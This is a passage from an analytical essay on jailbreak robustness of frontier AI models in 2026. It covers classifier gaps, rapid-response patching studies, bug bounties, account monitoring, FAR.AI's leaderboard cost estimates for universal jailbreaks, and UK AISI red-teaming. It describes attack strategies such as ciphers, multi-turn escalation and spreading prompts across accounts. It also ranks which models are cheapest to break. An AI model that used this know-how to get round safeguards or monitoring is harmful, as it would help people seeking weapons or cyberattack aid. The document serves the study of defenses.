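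If even 3 in 1,000 random combinations had been universal, the leaderboard's test would have had a 95% chance of finding one. Someone who recombines known techniques would therefore probably have to try hundreds of combinations to find a universal one. This is good evidence that low-effort, unskilled attacks rarely work on Fable 5. But the test excluded every method that adapts to the model's responses, including the one UK AISI used, so it is weak evidence of how much effort a skilled attacker would need.

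Anthropic has also added a check after each answer. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, since June 2026, Claude has written a short assessment, which the user never receives, of whether a conversation involved harm. On Fable 5, these assessments identified 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. They can't stop an answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may miss people who try to evade them. They can make attacks harder only if someone acts on them, for example by closing an account or repairing the classifier.

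### Ways around the classifiers

None of these figures applies to someone who can reach the model without going through the classifiers. The software error in the first contest was a small example of such a gap, and a much larger one became public in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of flagged conversations.

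Anthropic later had a model search the affected conversations for harmful biology. It marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clear misuse. But the company conceded that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. They would have faced only the model's trained refusals, the layer that attackers have found easiest to defeat. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its blocking classifiers for biology.

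## Can patching keep pace with new jailbreaks?

Classifiers make serious jailbreaks rarer, but attackers still find some, and the developer can then try to limit how long each one works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed relying on this much more, with developers getting better at noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly instead of looking for a defense that stops every one. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even the best new defenses, including circuit breakers, within hours of release.

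### From one example to a thousand

Rapid response starts when the developer finds a successful jailbreak, for instance by reviewing past conversations. A language model summarizes the trick and writes many new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests, a step called proliferation. The developer then trains a guard (a classifier that checks each prompt before the chatbot receives it) on these prompts and a similar number of harmless ones. The developer also adjusts the guard's threshold after training so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

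To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench from six known black-box strategies, including rewriting a request with a second model, hiding it in a cipher and leading up to it over several turns. They placed GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each behind Meta's open classifier, Llama Guard 2. For each strategy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 1,000 variants of the observed jailbreaks. The researchers then attacked the updated systems with new prompts, some in the same form as the observed jailbreaks and others in a form the guard hadn't seen, such as a different cipher.

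Of the five ways of using the variants that were compared, fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar forms and 93.6% on unseen ones. An attacker trying prompts at random would then need about 250 times as many attempts with a familiar form, but only about 16 times as many with an unseen one. Text-matching rules written by a language model also cut success on familiar forms more than fifteenfold, but did much worse on unseen ones. The other three methods, which helped less, were training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts, showing the guard the five most similar known attacks, and adding a written reminder to each user's prompt.

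All five methods increased refusals on a collection of real, harmless chatbot requests, and fine-tuning the guard increased them least. This comparison is probably biased in favor of fine-tuning, because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection. The guard may refuse more harmless requests from other sources.

Training on more variants made the fine-tuned guard much more effective. It let through 12% of attacks, averaged over familiar and unseen forms, when trained on one observed example and no variants, and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. This may be because a guard can learn a single example's topic or phrasing instead of the trick, which is the main thing a thousand examples on different topics have in common. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest reduced successful attacks by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker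 ones. The variant-writing model also sometimes dropped the harmful request while disguising it, and training a guard to block such prompts could teach it to refuse harmless ones.

This benchmark fixed its attacks in advance, so it did not test attackers who study the updated guard and try again. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer generates its patches might design jailbreaks to exploit that method.

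### Later tests

Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 with about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming of its classifiers. It divided them by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The false alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, which Anthropic thought it could reduce by adding harmless biology to the training data. Dividing by date is a fairer test than dividing at random because developers can't train on future attacks. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier and couldn't adapt to the new one.

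*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has used to update its guard since April 2026. Staff supply at least 30 examples of a new threat, and language models expand them into about 4,000 samples. Half of the samples are harmless, and some of these use the same style as the attack so that the guard doesn't simply learn to block the style. This mattered for role-play prompts, where the original guard caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The updated guard caught slightly more of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

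In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, some new disguises and others new subjects of harm. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the variants are weak in such languages, and staff took over. For each update, the company retrains the guard from scratch on all the data it has kept, and the earlier fixes held through six updates. But the system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't address the multi-turn attacks that human red-teamers used successfully. Ming and colleagues also didn't test it against attackers who adapted to each update.

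Academic researchers have proposed several other guards that update themselves. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, describe one that learns from its past failures. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, turn each successful attack into a stored rule that describes the attack's disguise but not its topic. They report that refusals of harmless requests didn't rise as the rules accumulated, and that the defense held up against an adaptive attack combining several disguises. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard against an automated attacker that keeps changing its methods, to try to prepare the guard for new attacks. The guard caught an average of 95% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. The inventors ran all these tests themselves, and in image research, inventors' own tests often overstated how well defenses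 worked.

### Somebody has to notice first

RapidResponseBench hands the defender examples of successful jailbreaks. A developer has to find them, and this may be harder than blocking them.

Automatic detection of new jailbreaks can fail completely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that updates itself when it detects prompts unlike its training data. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it flagged no prompts from two of them, both kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so it never adapted to those. It flagged only 20% to 60% of the prompts from the other four. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which uses dated jailbreaks from a public archive, avoids the expense of human labeling by having detectors label their own new training data. A detector that labels a new attack as harmless could then learn to let it through.

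Sangfor relies on people to discover new jailbreak techniques because it considers automatic detection unreliable. Its staff collect these techniques from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. They also confirm each threat before an update begins, which makes it harder for someone to corrupt the guard with misleading examples.

Bug bounties are another way to learn about jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic turned its time-limited contests into a continuing program and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums (Anthropic, 2025). By March 2026, it was paying up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that revealed detailed information about biological threats, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants get free access to the latest model with its current classifiers, and Anthropic also uses their attacks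 to test whether its monitoring detects them.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all ten questions using several different jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI (2026) had also started a separate public program in March that accepts reports of other kinds of misuse.

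In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 contests, the jailbreak also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation, so the company offered the reward for jailbreaks it would otherwise be slow to notice. The rewards can't be used to track the price of a jailbreak over time, because the models, questions and rules changed. OpenAI might have doubled its reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or to attract more people.

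A bounty works only if skilled people think it is worth their time. The four entrants who passed every level of Anthropic's public demo took an average of 50 hours. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that its top reward of $26,000 would pay $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took that long. But most people who try fail, so the demo paid about $15 an hour when everyone's hours are counted.

Participants in Anthropic's program and in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 program must keep their findings secret. Anthropic's participants need permission to disclose even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. This secrecy prevents other people from using the jailbreaks, but it also means outsiders can't check how long a fix took or whether it kept working.

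### Monitoring accounts and batches of messages

A company can also count flags by account, which can identify attackers with far more confidence than any single flag. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged about 0.05% of ordinary queries, so a user who sends 1,000 harmless queries would receive half a flag on average. If false alarms fell evenly on all users, fewer than one in a billion such users would receive ten. An attacker whose prompts trigger the classifier half the time would receive ten after about 20 prompts.

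Some users trigger more false alarms than others, however. A chemist may trigger the classifier every day, so staff need to review an account before closing it. An attacker can also spread his prompts over many accounts. To catch him, the company has to compare messages across accounts for signs of a coordinated search, such as thousands of slight variations on one prompt. Davies and colleagues recommended this kind of monitoring against automated attacks, but a skilled person who needs only a few messages would leave little to compare.

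Monitoring over time also requires the company to keep people's messages. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model to study and block jailbreaks. It acknowledges that this policy has hurt it with customers.

### How long does a fix take?

Published times measure different parts of the process:

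| Fix | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 experiment | 1.5 to 2.7 hours | Training and testing a classifier; release can add days |
| Anthropic, 2025 plan | Often 1 to 10 days | Adjusting the classifiers in response to a jailbreak |
| Ming and colleagues, automated | 16 to 24 hours | Confirming a threat, generating data and retraining |
| Ming and colleagues, by hand | 40 to 90 hours | Adding the same protection without the automated system |
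| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Up to 18 days | Government order to announcement of a new classifier |

The Fable 5 figure is a poor guide to ordinary patching because the model was offline throughout and Anthropic was also negotiating with the government. Anthropic has since announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

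None of these times includes the period before anyone noticed the jailbreak. Retraining is already fast, so detecting the jailbreak and safely releasing the fix probably take up most of the time that a jailbreak works.

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak lasts five days, new ones must appear at least 25 to 50 days apart on average for the prediction to hold. If automated tools produced one every week, a jailbreak would be available about 70% of the time. Even at one day in ten, a patient attacker could save his questions for the days when a jailbreak works. A project that needed 30 days of help would then take most of a year, which is a serious delay but might not stop him.

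### What patching does to the cost per use

Patching limits N, the number of uses that share a jailbreak's discovery cost. Suppose that monitoring notices each use of a jailbreak with probability d, that people use it r times a day, and that a patch takes T days once the company has noticed. The jailbreak then gets about

N = 1/d + rT

uses before it stops working. The first term is the average number of uses up to detection, and the second is the number during the repair.

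If a jailbreak cost $35,000 to find and people use it 20 times a day, these are the discovery costs per use:

| Chance of noticing each use | Patch in 5 days | Patch in 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $343 | $1,591 |
| 0.1% | $32 | $34 |

In an example with invented numbers, patching in one day instead of five makes each use of a jailbreak more than four times as expensive if detection is good, but makes almost no difference if detection is poor. A company that can retrain a classifier in two hours may therefore still gain little from doing so if its detection is poor. Anthropic deliberately left its February 2025 demo unpatched, so that contest provides no evidence about the effect of patching speed.

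Detection matters more than patching speed most clearly when a jailbreak is kept private. Suppose a group finds its own jailbreak and uses it for 50 answers. If monitoring notices half of all uses, the group will almost certainly be caught early. If it notices one in a thousand, all 50 have a 95% chance of going unnoticed. Anthropic considers this threat unlikely, because the group would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty hunters and everyone who posts jailbreaks publicly. A black-market seller would also have to avoid customers who might report the jailbreak. Bounties help, since someone who buys a jailbreak for less than the reward could profit by turning it in. But bounty programs pay only people they have accepted, and a group that wants a weapon has no reason to sell. Anthropic says it will monitor black markets for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than its reward.

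Patching also does little against someone who needs only one session. Peng and colleagues say rapid response is suitable when each failure does limited harm, but may be inadequate on its own when one answer can cause great damage. They hope people will often try a new jailbreak on something trivial first, which would warn the developer, but a careful attacker could test it on another company's model instead. Rapid response is better suited to stopping weapons projects that require weeks of help. Anthropic found that even demo participants who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one. A jailbreak that needs this much adjustment for each question gives the company more time to respond.

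Small changes can also let a jailbreak keep working after a patch. After the update in the 2024 benchmark, familiar forms of a jailbreak worked at 0.4% of their original success rate, and unseen forms at 6.4%. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. An attacker who has such a system, or who can rerun an automated search like the UK AI Security Institute's, doesn't have to start again after each patch. The defender's best response is to patch the method, not just the prompt. Anthropic has some evidence that training against one category of jailbreak also protects against others, but it expects some attacks to require entirely different defenses. Its draft severity scale allows staff to raise the rating of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix.

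Patching has no effect on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so once someone finds a jailbreak that works on their copy, they can keep using it. A company that hosts an open model can still update the guard around its own service. Sangfor's guard is itself built on an open model, Qwen3.

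## How widely have the gains spread?

Most of the evidence for stronger defenses comes from Anthropic's models and from requests about chemical and biological weapons. Attackers can choose other companies' models, and many attackers want help with things other than these weapons. To find out whether jailbreaking has become harder in general, researchers need to test several companies' systems on several kinds of harm.

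In May 2024 the leading chatbots seemed about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested four widely used models, which it didn't name. When its researchers tried basic attacks five times in a row, all four gave harmful answers 90% to 100% of the time.

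### Ten minutes and seven hours

The most striking evidence of progress since then comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The Institute chose which two systems to compare, and it did not name them or the companies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

An outsider therefore can't tell whether one company made its product forty times harder to jailbreak or two companies had different standards all along. The second explanation is plausible because the Institute also tested two recent models on biological misuse, and its experts took far longer to jailbreak one than the other. If models of about the same age can differ that much, comparing a weak older model with a strong newer one could give a large ratio even if most models hadn't improved.

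Some accounts have since presented the figure as a general trend. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* states that the time rose from minutes to hours "across multiple model generations". AISI's own summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, makes the narrower claim that the time is increasing for certain models and categories of request, and that "this progress is not universal".

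The two times also cover different kinds of work. The 10 minutes went into applying a published weakness, which is roughly what each use would take, while the 7 hours went into developing a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, the next user might also need only minutes until the developer patched it. The comparison is still good evidence that published jailbreaks no longer worked on the stronger system, since the expert would presumably have used one if any had.

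### Where companies put the effort

The Institute attributes the improvement to added layers, including new safety training at OpenAI, constitutional classifiers at Anthropic and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. Developers have concentrated these layers on biological weapons. When the Institute's experts attacked one model on different subjects, they found jailbreaks much faster outside biology. Even within one subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

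The gains vary by subject partly because companies build some classifiers for a single subject, and partly because some subjects have more legitimate uses, which makes it harder to block attackers without blocking everyone else. In its GPT-5.6 Sol system card (July 2026), OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 94.8% of a difficult set of biology examples but only 80.6% of a similar set on cyberattacks. It missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyberattack examples, although the two sets may not be equally hard.

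The gains depend as much on whether a model is open or closed as on the subject of the request. The Institute's experts jailbroke open models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well defended closed models.

More capable models are not reliably safer. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced scientific knowledge, with how often attacks from a public contest on AI agents succeeded against them. In a linear fit, the capability scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This supports Wei and colleagues' argument that larger models alone would not solve the problem, although the data come from attacks on agents. The Institute also repeats their warning about monitors that understand less than the model they protect. It concludes that a defense's strength depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

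OpenAI's trained refusals show that a newer model may gain little without that effort. On OpenAI's most serious biology test requests, GPT-5.4 avoided an unsafe answer 96.1% of the time, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.4%. But GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless biology requests in the same tests, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the newer model far more useful to biologists while keeping its refusals of dangerous requests roughly as strong.

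### Fifteen hundred attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tried to compare companies under the same conditions. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, it collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500. The team then tested all 1,500 on the main models of four companies.

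A combination counted as universal if it passed the leaderboard's 75% threshold in at least one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each subject had 72 requests, half of them technical and half openly harmful. The number of trials an attacker needs on average follows from the share of combinations that worked:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Average trials to find one | Universal, of 500 by the expert | Average trials to find one |
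|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 16 | 385 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 56 | 231 | 2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | about 330 or more | 0 | about 165 or more |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | about 330 or more | 0 | about 165 or more |

Chance has some effect on these averages. Jailbreaks succeeded in 63 of 1,000 trials on Grok, so its true average is probably between 13 and 20 trials per success. Gemini had 18 successful jailbreaks, which puts its true average probably between 35 and 88. The ranges don't overlap, so Gemini was almost certainly harder to jailbreak by this method.

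When every trial fails, the results can still limit how common universal jailbreaks are. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random trials would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003 and 1/p ≈ 334

This is an upper limit on the share of trials that succeed, and the true share could be far lower, or zero. But 334 trials is a lower limit on the average number needed, and an individual attacker might need fewer. If the share were 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 trials.

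The expert's results suggest that knowledge helps an attacker more than a large budget does. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones, even though the expert hadn't designed them for any particular model. An attacker with that list would usually need one or two tries. The same knowledge produced no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

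### Turning trials into dollars

FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak costs about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages are the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The implied total cost of the search is about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or $4 to $5 per combination.

A more detailed estimate applies to an attacker who wants help with one particular subject and stops after finding one universal jailbreak. Its formula is

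cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V/W) × R

Here c is the average price of a query, and s is the share of combinations that pass a quick screen on 8 requests. Those that pass get a full test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. V is the number of combinations tested and W is the number expected to pass both stages, so V/W is the average number of combinations the attacker has to try.

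R raises the estimate when the successful combinations resemble one another. FAR.AI reasons, correctly, that ten versions of one trick reveal fewer weaknesses than ten different tricks. But similarity shouldn't matter to an attacker who draws combinations at random, because his chance of success depends only on how many work, so R probably overstates the effort he needs. Similarity matters more to the developer, who might be able to block ten versions of one trick with a single patch.

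The formula gives these prices:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

An attacker who skipped the screen and fully tested every combination would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. Wasteful testing can thus make the same system look about 5 to 11 times as expensive to break. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

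Where the search found nothing, FAR.AI gives a minimum of $14,200. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses that minimum to report a gap of more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models. However, it calculates Grok's price as a simple average and the minimum with the detailed formula. With the detailed formula for both, the minimum is 69 to 139 times Grok's price, depending on the subject, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The gap is still very large, and it could be larger because $14,200 is only a minimum.

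The $14,200 figure is best read as a sign that the search failed. It is the same for every model and subject where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok, even though testing a combination cost more on Gemini than on Grok. FAR.AI describes it, with 95% confidence, as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it is based on an average number of trials, so a lucky attacker could spend less. All the prices also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which took skilled people time to build.

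Biology was the only subject in which none of the four models had a universal jailbreak. This fits the Institute's finding that developers defend biology most heavily. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

Grading errors make the biology result less certain, however. FAR.AI used automatic graders, and its staff checked 600 of their verdicts by hand. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of all successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. They probably do better on strong jailbreaks, since the ten for Grok 4.3 did count as universal. This problem affects the Claude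 and GPT results less, because staff who read 100 answers each from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no missed successes.

### Do other rankings agree?

Other tests also show a wide spread, although they measure different things. F5 Labs (2026) reports that in July 2026 the latest leading models scored between about 38% and 53% on capability, but from 16 (Grok 4.3) to 93 (Claude Sonnet 5) on its security index, where higher is better. Conley and Chang found that single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time across their 15 models. F5 and Conley and Chang's company both sell security products, but in both tests, as on the leaderboard, recent Claude models were among the hardest to jailbreak and some Grok models were among the easiest.

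A model's settings can change how it ranks against others, as reasoning mode did for Grok 4.1 Fast in Conley and Chang's tests. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that reasoning is off by default on that model and the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reports such differences. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, so both might cost even less to jailbreak at lower settings. It first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, which should have made the attacks easier.

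A company can also move up the rankings quickly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in the tracker's prompt injection tests, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an open model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest of 13 models to attack in Gray Swan's earlier contest. These figures don't show that Google has made the same progress against jailbreaks. On chemical and biological misuse, the article reports only that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

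### Experts against GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many combinations would have taken too many resources, though it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the strongest defenses. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI summarizes in the July 2026 system card, did let attackers adapt.

The Institute tested OpenAI's system in rounds, reporting the jailbreaks it found so that OpenAI could improve the system before the next round. In every round, its experts found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some of these worked throughout long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before release, but the Institute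 expects that further testing would find similar ones.

A jailbreak that works for a whole task spares the attacker from needing a separate one for each exchange with the model. OpenAI had argued that this need would reduce the model's performance and sharply raise the attacker's costs, since a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. The previous model, GPT-5.5, had a similar weakness. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including requests to agents over several exchanges.

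The Institute's experts had what is sometimes called grey-box access, which an ordinary attacker would lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that checks answers for safety, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, but the system card doesn't indicate how much longer. It also gives no exact times or grading threshold for the Institute's jailbreaks, so they can't be compared directly with the 7 hours from 2025.

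OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors in an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak tax, or loss in performance, was under 1%. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10%, and OpenAI then reduced it to zero for that attack. The search would have cost about $700,000 at an assumed dollar an hour, but the Institute's experts still found other jailbreaks. A defense can therefore withstand a very large automated search and still fail against skilled people who know how it works.

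The leaderboard and the Institute's tests are compatible because they involve different attackers. Someone who combines published techniques without adapting them would probably fail hundreds of times against GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert with inside information might succeed in an afternoon, at least in the cyber domain and before OpenAI's latest repairs. Neither set of results shows how long a skilled outsider would need if he adapted his attacks but risked losing his account.

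### Switching to a weaker model

In the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI concludes from its results that frontier AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". If Claude refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try Grok instead.

This is right for any task that the weaker model can do well enough. Suppose that a task needs ability a and that model i costs c_i to jailbreak. The attacker then pays

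min c_i, taken over all models with ability of at least a

By FAR.AI's estimate, an attacker who could get all the chemical help he wanted from Grok 4.5 would pay about $102 for it. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak wouldn't change that price. The added protection would matter only for tasks that Claude can do and Grok can't.

Such differences in ability can be large. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the Institute turned off models' safeguards, to measure ability alone, and asked them to take over a well-protected simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An attacker who had to fall back from Astra to a model no better than GPT-5.6 Sol could no longer do this task, however easy the weaker model was to jailbreak.

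Attacks would be harder on a real network than in this test, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the Institute intended. But the test also shows how cheap the computing for an attack could become. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a jailbreak cost several thousand dollars, it would account for most of the cost of a single attack, though an attacker could spread that expense over many targets.

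Other models eventually catch up, including open ones, which attackers can use without a jailbreak once someone has removed their refusals. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap also applies to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open model of similar ability could appear between January and April 2027. Astra's safeguards would then have delayed attackers by a few months at most on cyber tasks, and by less if another company released an equally capable but less protected closed model first.

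The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer. It gives defenders time to use the same abilities to find and repair software flaws before most attackers gain those abilities. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders find and repair the flaws and how long every model with these abilities stays well protected.

Developers might keep dangerous abilities out of open models by removing the relevant material from their training data. In October 2026 the Institute tested this on open models that work with proteins. It found that the method was effective and selective but might not hold up against later fine-tuning.

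Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defenses against people who want to do as much harm as possible with AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, partly because of OpenAI's and Anthropic's results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Switching between the four companies' main models gave FAR.AI's automated attacker a way around a refusal in chemistry for about a hundred dollars, but no cheap way around one in biology.

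## Is a higher cost enough to rely on?

A company that puts a dangerous model behind good safeguards accepts that someone could still jailbreak it. It relies on jailbreaks taking more effort or money than the people it fears can or will spend. Whether this is reasonable depends mainly on who those people are and how much harm one of them could do.

### Putting most people off

The case for relying on a higher cost assumes that most people who might want to cause a disaster have little skill, money or patience. Safeguards then only have to make the project take longer than such a person is willing to spend on it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak is $35,000, which is more than such a novice could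 offer, so someone with a jailbreak to sell and only one such buyer would earn more by reporting it, though a seller with several buyers might not.

Making jailbreaks harder also gives other protections time to develop. Clymer and colleagues point out that society can reduce the damage from a successful attack, or make one less likely, for instance by using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. The delay helps little if nobody uses it for such work.

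Other kinds of security also usually just make attacks slower or harder. A safe that takes a burglar an hour to open is good enough for a bank if the police arrive in ten minutes. But a bank can insure its money and survive a burglary. Deaths from an engineered epidemic can't be undone, so safeguards against biological weapons may need a far lower failure rate than a bank would accept.

### When one success is enough

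If a single success can be catastrophic, deterring most attackers may not remove most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices a year each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one capable group has a 1 in 50 chance. The novices then account for 0.01 expected catastrophes a year and the group for 0.02. Safeguards that deterred 90% of the novices but not the group would reduce the total from 0.03 to 0.021, or by 30%.

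Capable groups may gain less from a chatbot in some weapons projects because they already have experts, but this argument is less convincing for cyberattacks. Anthropic evidently thinks that a model could help skilled attackers too, since its draft severity scale gives the highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences.

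A high cost also protects less once a jailbreak spreads, because people who copy it don't have to pay to discover it. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the building blocks of some working jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. Automation can also make discovery cheaper, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's $330 attack. Either change can happen after a model's release, so a company that relies on cost has to keep measuring it and be ready to restrict the model if the cost falls.

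### From jailbreaking time to expected harm

A safety case can connect the measured effort a jailbreak takes to the decision whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety cases based on a model's inability to do serious harm. It also describes safety cases based on safeguards, which a developer needs once the model has dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote an example of the second kind for an imaginary company.

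The company first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to a disaster. Red-teamers try to get them answered, in any order and by any method. They earn a bonus for success and hold no shares in the company, so they have no reason to go easy on it. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). The result for each red-teamer is a curve, E(r), of the time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

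The company tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red-teamers little time to look for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have closed their account, then adds the time that another team needed to get around its identity checks. The company also updates its defenses during the test, after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Otherwise, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set answered in one sitting, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day, and the company might patch the jailbreak before he finished.

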